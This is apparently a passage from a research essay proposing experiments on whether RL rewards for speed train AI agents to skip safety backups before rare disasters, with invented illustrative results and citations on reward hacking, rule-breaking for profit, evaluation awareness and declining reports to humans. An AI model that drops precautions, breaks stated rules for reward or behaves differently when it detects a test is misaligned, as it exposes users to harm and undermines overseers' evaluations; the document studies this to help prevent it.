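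A reward premium for risky behavior can also have no effect if the agent rarely behaves that way to begin with. RL strengthens only behavior that the agent tries, and many methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If the agent skips the backup in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each task, about 92% of the groups of eight contain no skipped backup. The agent can't learn from those groups that skipping would have scored higher.

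Some developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting behavior. For a single choice with the standard form of this penalty, the best policy satisfies

new odds of skipping = old odds × e^(premium ÷ penalty weight)

The odds are the probability of skipping divided by the probability of making the backup. Suppose the agent starts by skipping 1% of backups. If the premium equals the penalty weight, the rate rises to 2.7%. If the premium is ten times the penalty weight, it rises to 99.6%. The effect of a premium therefore depends on how strongly the penalty holds the agent to its old habit. Mehta and colleagues and Raoof and colleagues both trained without this penalty. Without it, even a tiny premium could eventually lead the agent to skip most backups, although training may end long before that happens.

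Both teams also rescaled rewards among attempts at the same task, which shrinks a huge loss but also magnifies a tiny bonus for saved time. If eight attempts succeed equally well except that one saves a moment by skipping the backup, that attempt's rescaled reward is about 2.5, however small the bonus. If some attempts fail, the bonus stays small next to the difference between success and failure. The effect is therefore strongest on tasks the agent has already mastered. Ye and colleagues turned off this rescaling, and neither Mehta and colleagues nor Raoof and colleagues rewarded speed, so these runs don't measure how much the effect matters.

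Some evidence suggests that working habits change easily. The run on short programming problems nearly doubled the agent's self-correction in only 48 updates. In the clinical experiment, the number of questions fell by more than half.

But training doesn't always produce the behavior that earns a premium. In the programming run, an attempt that exceeded its 30-minute limit earned nothing, which gave the agent a strong reason to finish quickly. Yet late in training it reasoned at increasing length, until about 80% of its attempts ran out of time and the average reward fell from about 0.5 to below 0.15. Raoof and colleagues used a version saved before this collapse. An agent can also lose a useful precaution without any premium, as in the hot stove effect.

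These experiments involved work habits, and their results may not carry over to habits that safety training has reinforced. No published study seems to have tested whether a safety habit survives when skipping it has a small reward advantage. The most useful evidence would be how often an agent takes a precaution before RL, and how that rate changes as the reward advantage for skipping it grows. The skeptics would have a strong case if the rate held steady until the advantage became large, but not if it fell with even the smallest advantage. It would also help to know whether safety training protects precautions it never specifically covered, since an agent may refuse to help with a cyberattack and still skip a backup.

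Such measurements would have to be precise, because a small change in a habit can double the risk. At the corruption rate used in these examples, an agent that makes 99% of its backups would average one disaster per million deployments. If training lowers its backup rate to 98%, the average rises to two.

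## Experiments that could settle the question

Nobody has compared agents trained on samples that contain no disaster, with and without a premium, although simulation would make the comparison practical. The experiment described here is a proposal, and its results are invented to show how real ones could be interpreted. It runs the deployment agent in a simulator, where losing a database harms nobody.

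### Eight ways to train the same agent

Every run starts from the same language model and trains it on simulated deployments that never corrupt any data. The experimenters switch three settings on or off independently.

One setting controls whether the agent gains anything by skipping the backup. In half of the runs, skipping it saves time worth 2 points. In the other half, the clock stops while the agent copies the database, so skipping earns nothing.

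The experiment also varies whether the agent practices the rare situation, a dangerous update to a database spread over several machines. The usual copy command copies only one of those machines, so an agent that doesn't notice this makes a useless backup. During practice episodes, the agent says whether the update endangers the data and makes a complete copy when told to. It earns points for correct answers and complete copies, and it never loses points for lost data. Runs without practice get the same number of extra ordinary episodes instead.

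The last setting is a fee of 5 points for each skipped backup. This equals the average loss from skipping, so the agent has the right incentive on average without ever seeing a disaster. Any attempted backup avoids the fee, even an incomplete one. If the usual copy were enough to protect the data, the fee would also prevent losses by an agent that can't recognize danger, because that agent would copy everything.

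After training, the experimenters place each agent in the rare situation many times, with an update that always corrupts the data. Exposure is the share of these tests in which the agent has no complete copy. Three settings give eight conditions, and 20 seeds in each make 160 runs:

| Skipping saves time | Practice | Fee | Net score for skipping | Exposure if selection is the cause | Exposure if brittleness is the cause |
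|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 | Low | High |
| Yes | No | No | +2 | High | High |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | Low | Low |
| Yes | Yes | No | +2 | High | Low |
| No | No | Yes | −5 | Low | High |
| Yes | No | Yes | −3 | Low | High |
| No | Yes | Yes | −5 | Low | Low |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | −3 | Low | Low |

Practice should fix brittleness, because the agent learns to recognize the danger and make a proper copy. It should leave selected-for exposure in place, because skipping the copy is still advantageous on every ordinary deployment. The fee should remove selected-for exposure by making skipping a net loss, but it should leave brittleness in place, because the agent learns nothing from it about databases on several machines. Ordinary training resembles the condition with a premium, no practice and no fee, where both explanations predict high exposure.

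*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested a similar premium and penalty. Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated work in which breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on requests to an outside service, earned more than any way of obeying it. On one task, profitable violations rose from 12.5% of attempts before training to 70.8% after it. When the model was trained with a penalty for breaking rules, there were none in 48 attempts. That model still used a larger allowance in 93.8% of attempts when it had permission, so the penalty had not just made it avoid larger allowances altogether.

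Shen's model could read the rules and had many chances to break them, so the study doesn't test the effect of a disaster missing from the sample. But it does show that the length of training matters. When breaking the rule was profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, the rate of profitable violations reached 18.8%, compared with 81.3% when it was profitable in all of them. After longer training on the quarter mixture, the rate rose to 97.9%. The proposed experiment should therefore test agents at several points in training, because a premium that has no effect early on may have a large one later.

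Twenty seeds may be needed because a few can mislead. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, used RL to teach a model one answer format, then asked it for another. The share of responses in the requested format fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five seeds and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. *CRAX* (2026), a study of simulated robots, ran each method with 20 seeds in each of eight environments and found that three seeds alone were not enough to show which methods were better.

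If exposure varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points between two conditions. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 140 runs each. Language models cost more to train than simulated robots, so a team would probably start with a small model.

### A second danger for comparison

A reward for speed might make the agent learn less about everything, besides changing its habit of making backups. To detect this broader effect, the experimenters add a *comparison hazard*, a second danger that is just as rare and also absent from training, but for which the unsafe behavior earns no extra reward.

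For example, the file containing the new version might arrive damaged, and installing it would also destroy the data. The agent can check the file first. The clock stops during this check in every run, so skipping it never saves scored time.

The experimenters test every agent on both dangers. These invented results are for agents with neither practice nor a fee:

| Cause | No complete backup, with premium | No complete backup, without premium | Damaged file installed, with premium | Damaged file installed, without premium |
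|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 70% | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| Brittleness | 45% | 44% | 46% | 45% |

The premium's effect on backups, minus its effect on file checks, is then

selection: (70% − 25%) − (27% − 25%) = 43 points

brittleness: (45% − 44%) − (46% − 45%) = 0 points

This subtraction can also remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The reward for saved minutes might teach the agent to rush in general, so that it skips file checks too. If the premium raised failures on damaged files from 25% to 55%, the result would drop from 43 points to 15. Yet all 45 points of the increase in backup failures would still be selected-for exposure, because they would disappear without the premium. The experimenters should therefore report both 45 points as the premium's total effect and 15 points as the part specific to backups.

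The two dangers also need to be about equally difficult. If the starting model already caught nearly every damaged file, general damage from the premium might barely show on that test. A pilot study could adjust both tests until the starting model fails each about a third of the time, leaving room for change in either direction.

### Letting disasters into the sample

No disaster occurs in the 160 runs, so they can't show whether a larger sample would have removed the problem. A second stage would let disasters happen and charge the agent for them in full, with no cap on losses and no rescaling of rewards. The experimenters vary n × p, the expected number of disasters in training. With 1,000 skipped backups, the conditions are:

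| Expected disasters (n × p) | Chance of disaster per skipped backup | Loss per disaster | Samples with no disaster | Samples in which skipping looks profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 points | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 points | 37% | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 500 points | 0.004% | 1% |

Skipping loses 5 points on average in every row, so the rows differ only in how often that loss shows up in training. If the danger goes unnoticed because the training sample is finite, exposure should fall as disasters enter the sample.

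Brittle agents should improve too, because each disaster is also an example to learn from. Half of the runs must therefore have no premium, which makes six conditions and adds 120 runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that as n × p rises from 0.1 to 10, exposure falls from 68% to 18% with a premium and from 25% to 11% without one. The 14-point fall without a premium is the result of agents learning from the disasters they saw. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 43 points to 7, and only this 36-point reduction counts as evidence for selection.

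Exposure may fall more slowly than the table suggests. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a flawed automatic grader and audited some of their attempts at random. An audit replaced the flawed grade with a better one and penalized the model for undeserved credit. They varied the audit rate from 2% to 20% and adjusted the penalty to keep its expected size constant. Raising the rate tenfold increased how often judges preferred the model's answers by about 4 points, and rare audits with large penalties did barely better than no audits. A standard run had about 307,000 attempts, so the rare audits apparently had little effect even though a 2% rate would produce about 6,000 of them.

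One possible reason is that huge, rare penalties are hard to optimize. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) proves that gradient training can fail on such problems at any step size, because small steps make little progress and large ones overshoot. In its analysis, training worked if it began from a solution that was already safe and used a sampling method that concentrated on the rare event. The experimenters could repeat the condition with ten expected disasters, starting from a deployment agent that already makes almost every backup. If exposure stays low in that run but doesn't fall in the run from the ordinary start, the optimizer is a better explanation than the sample size.

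Agents can also forget how to avoid a disaster, because once they avoid it they stop experiencing it, and further training can overwrite what they learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that a standard algorithm kept returning to catastrophic states in simple environments for as long as it continued learning. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten after it had mastered the video game Pong.

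After an early disaster, agents could start skipping again because they forget what they learned from it, or because training selects for the premium that skipping earns by saving time. Selection can bring skipping back only if it saves time, but forgetting should do so either way. Testing the agents at regular intervals after each disaster would help separate the two explanations.

### Measuring failures that almost never happen

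Placing an agent in a rare situation takes far fewer tests than waiting for the situation to arise naturally. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 corrupts data and an agent fails to protect the data in a quarter of those cases. It then loses data once in 40,000 deployments. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 losses, or 4 million deployments. For 160 such agents, that makes 640 million deployments, which would take one machine about 1,200 years at a minute each. If every test starts in the rare situation, 400 tests per agent give about 100 failures.

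However, these tests cover only dangers that the experimenters thought of. To find others, they could use a search method introduced by Uesato and colleagues in 2018, who trained a network to predict failure from the starting conditions. The training data came from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then drew many starting conditions at random, tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The search typically needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the simulated humanoid, and 198 times fewer for a simulated car.

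After finding a failure, testers can estimate how often it happens with *importance sampling*, which means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each result proportionally less weight. If testers present a certain kind of database 1,000 times as often as customers do, each loss on it counts as one-thousandth of a loss. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three.

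Selection for hidden risk would undermine a predictor trained on early versions of the system, because a version that hasn't yet learned to skip backups would fail less often than the final one. The experimenters should therefore train their predictor on agents from all eight conditions and search equally hard for failures in each.

A language model can also fail by chance in a situation it usually handles well. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a copy of the model until a rare output becomes common, then use importance sampling to estimate its original probability. For outputs rarer than one in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, though the largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes the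 model's internal activations instead of its parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling effort toward partly written responses that seem closer to failure. These methods would help most with agents that make almost every backup, because 400 tests of such an agent might produce no failures.

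Another approach extrapolates from near-failures. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model fails on each test query, even if no failure has occurred, and convert it to the score −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, fit a straight line and extend it. For a simplified example with two points, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1% chance of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 3% chance. The line through these points gives about 7% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

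The line is unreliable if the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that it under-predicted the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested on toxic prompts from real users. The deployment agent could easily have the same problem. Its near-failures on ordinary databases may reveal little about how it would behave on databases spread over several machines, so a forecast is a poor substitute for testing the agent on such a database.

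Schwarzer and Niekum also train models to make the forecasts more accurate. In one test, an agent crossed a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training on the forecast error reduced the squared error on new layouts by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to earn more reward (15). With a simple correction to the forecasts as well, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively. The method needs examples of the rare layouts during training, and in this test it also made the agent safer. Using it before measuring exposure in the eight conditions would therefore change that exposure. It makes more sense afterward, for an agent that a company intends to deploy. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which could be dangerous outside a simulator.

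### What could make the results misleading

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that agents that recognize a test may behave better or worse than in real use. Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behavior, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning changed their answers little, if at all.

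If agents in all eight conditions recognize the tests equally often, much of the effect of recognition should cancel in comparisons between conditions. But if recognition makes every agent behave perfectly, the conditions will show no difference. Practice could also make the rare situation more familiar and therefore less suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition by asking models to tell test records from records of real use. Giving agents from each condition the same task would show whether recognition differs between conditions. The case study also warns that high-stakes tasks may unavoidably look like tests, because models seldom encounter them in real use.

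RL reinforces an agent's written reasoning along with its actions, so a fee for skipping backups could strengthen a general concern about danger. The agent would then inspect databases more carefully, which would reduce brittleness as well. The comparison hazard can reveal this, because a fee for skipped backups should not change how often the agent checks files. If the frequency of file checks does change, a fall in exposure with the fee is weaker evidence for selection.

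Practice could similarly teach caution by rewarding the agent for making backups. To prevent this, the experimenters can tell the agent to deploy without a backup in half of the practice episodes and reward it equally for complying. They should also count backups in ordinary deployments. If agents that practiced make more backups than agents that didn't, practice has changed their habits as well as their skill.

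Removing a reward and retraining can mislead even when done correctly. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that an agent's training objective and a weakened version of it can have the same best policy, so a difference between two trained agents may come from an arbitrary choice between equally good options. In the proposed experiment, making a backup and skipping it likewise earn the same score when there is no premium or fee, so an agent could end up always skipping even though training never favored it. Such drift could hide a real effect of the premium. Averaging over 20 seeds reduces random drift, and testing the starting model would show whether agents without a premium all drift in the same direction. The conditions with a fee avoid the tie because backing up always scores higher there.

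Even a clear result from a small model might not carry over to larger ones. Shen says it is untested whether the increase in violations grows with model size. A company's agent may also have stronger habits from safety training, or a much smaller premium relative to everything else that affects its score. Repeating the main comparison with several model sizes and other precautions would show how general the mechanism is. Finding out how common such premiums are would require records from real training.

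### Using the checkpoints and records that developers already have

Developers can start without any new training. They can compare rewards for attempts at the same task with and without a precaution to see whether the agent earned more by skipping it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, recommends storing each component of the reward separately, along with the version of the scoring code. With these records, developers could tell whether a higher reward came from saved time or better work, and could recalculate old scores without the reward for time.

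Attempts with and without a backup may differ in other ways. For example, an agent might skip backups mainly on easy tasks. A stronger test would restart stored attempts just before the agent decides whether to make a backup, as Anthropic did when it replayed parts of its incidents, and force the agent to make one in half of the restarts.

A premium in the records doesn't prove that the agent learned from it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) found that trained models showed only about 17% to 23% of their reward model's preference. Recalculated scores have the same limitation, because they show how a different reward would have ranked old attempts but not what the agent would have learned from that reward.

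Saved checkpoints can show when a behavior changed. Wang and colleagues found that, in public checkpoints from three series of models, the use of formatting such as lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better-rated of two responses. It stayed about the same in the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits their finding that one of their own preference-based graders rewarded formatting too much, although the two stages also differed in other ways.

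Developers should test many checkpoints, because comparing only two can mislead. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of agents trained to work in teams, agents reported problems to humans less often as training went on in two of three scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, however, reporting was lowest around steps 165 to 170 and had returned to its step-50 level by step 190. Testing only steps 50 and 170 would make the loss look lasting, and testing only steps 50 and 190 would miss it. *Avalon-M1* proposes that training may have neglected reporting because it never rewarded it, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

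To get evidence about the cause, developers can continue training from one checkpoint with two different rewards. *The Missing Half* (2026) shows that when RL rewarded a model only for its code, the share of attempts that risked leaking sensitive data fell quickly to a low level, but when the reward also covered following instructions, that risk increased during training. For the deployment agent, the two continuations would differ only in whether saved minutes earn points, and the developers would test both on the dangerous update and the damaged file. Even a few seeds of each would be more informative than a long series of checkpoints from one run. But if the original training had already established the habit, removing the points for saved minutes late in training might not reverse it, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than one from a fresh start.

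### Results that would count against each side

The strongest evidence against the selection explanation would be that the premium makes agents skip backups on ordinary deployments, but they still protect the data in the rare situation. Training would then have rewarded the habit without creating the hidden danger. If the premium doesn't increase skipping even on ordinary deployments, the result is less decisive because 2 points may be too small a reward. The experimenters should try larger premiums before concluding that selection doesn't happen.

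The second stage could also provide evidence against selection. If exposure falls by the same amount with and without a premium as the sample grows to include disasters, the larger sample helps by providing examples of the danger, not by correcting a misleading reward.

The brittleness explanation would be hard to defend if agents with practice could identify the dangerous update and copy the whole database on request, but still lost data in most tests when skipping the copy had earned a premium. It would be even harder to defend if the fee then prevented most of those losses, since the fee adds no information about which updates are dangerous.

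Both explanations could also be partly right. Suppose the premium raises exposure from 25% to 70% without practice, but only from 10% to 12% with practice. The premium would then have caused 45 points of exposure in agents that could not recognize the danger, but only 2 points in those that could. A company could prevent most of the losses by changing the score or widening the training data, whichever was cheaper. If neither practice nor the fee reduced exposure, the next step would be to examine the starting model's habits.

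A result near zero counts against selection only if it is precise. With 20 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions extends about 9 points either way. An estimated effect of 2 points would therefore be compatible with a true effect of 11 points, which would be enough to raise the disaster rate from 25% to 36%, an increase of almost half.
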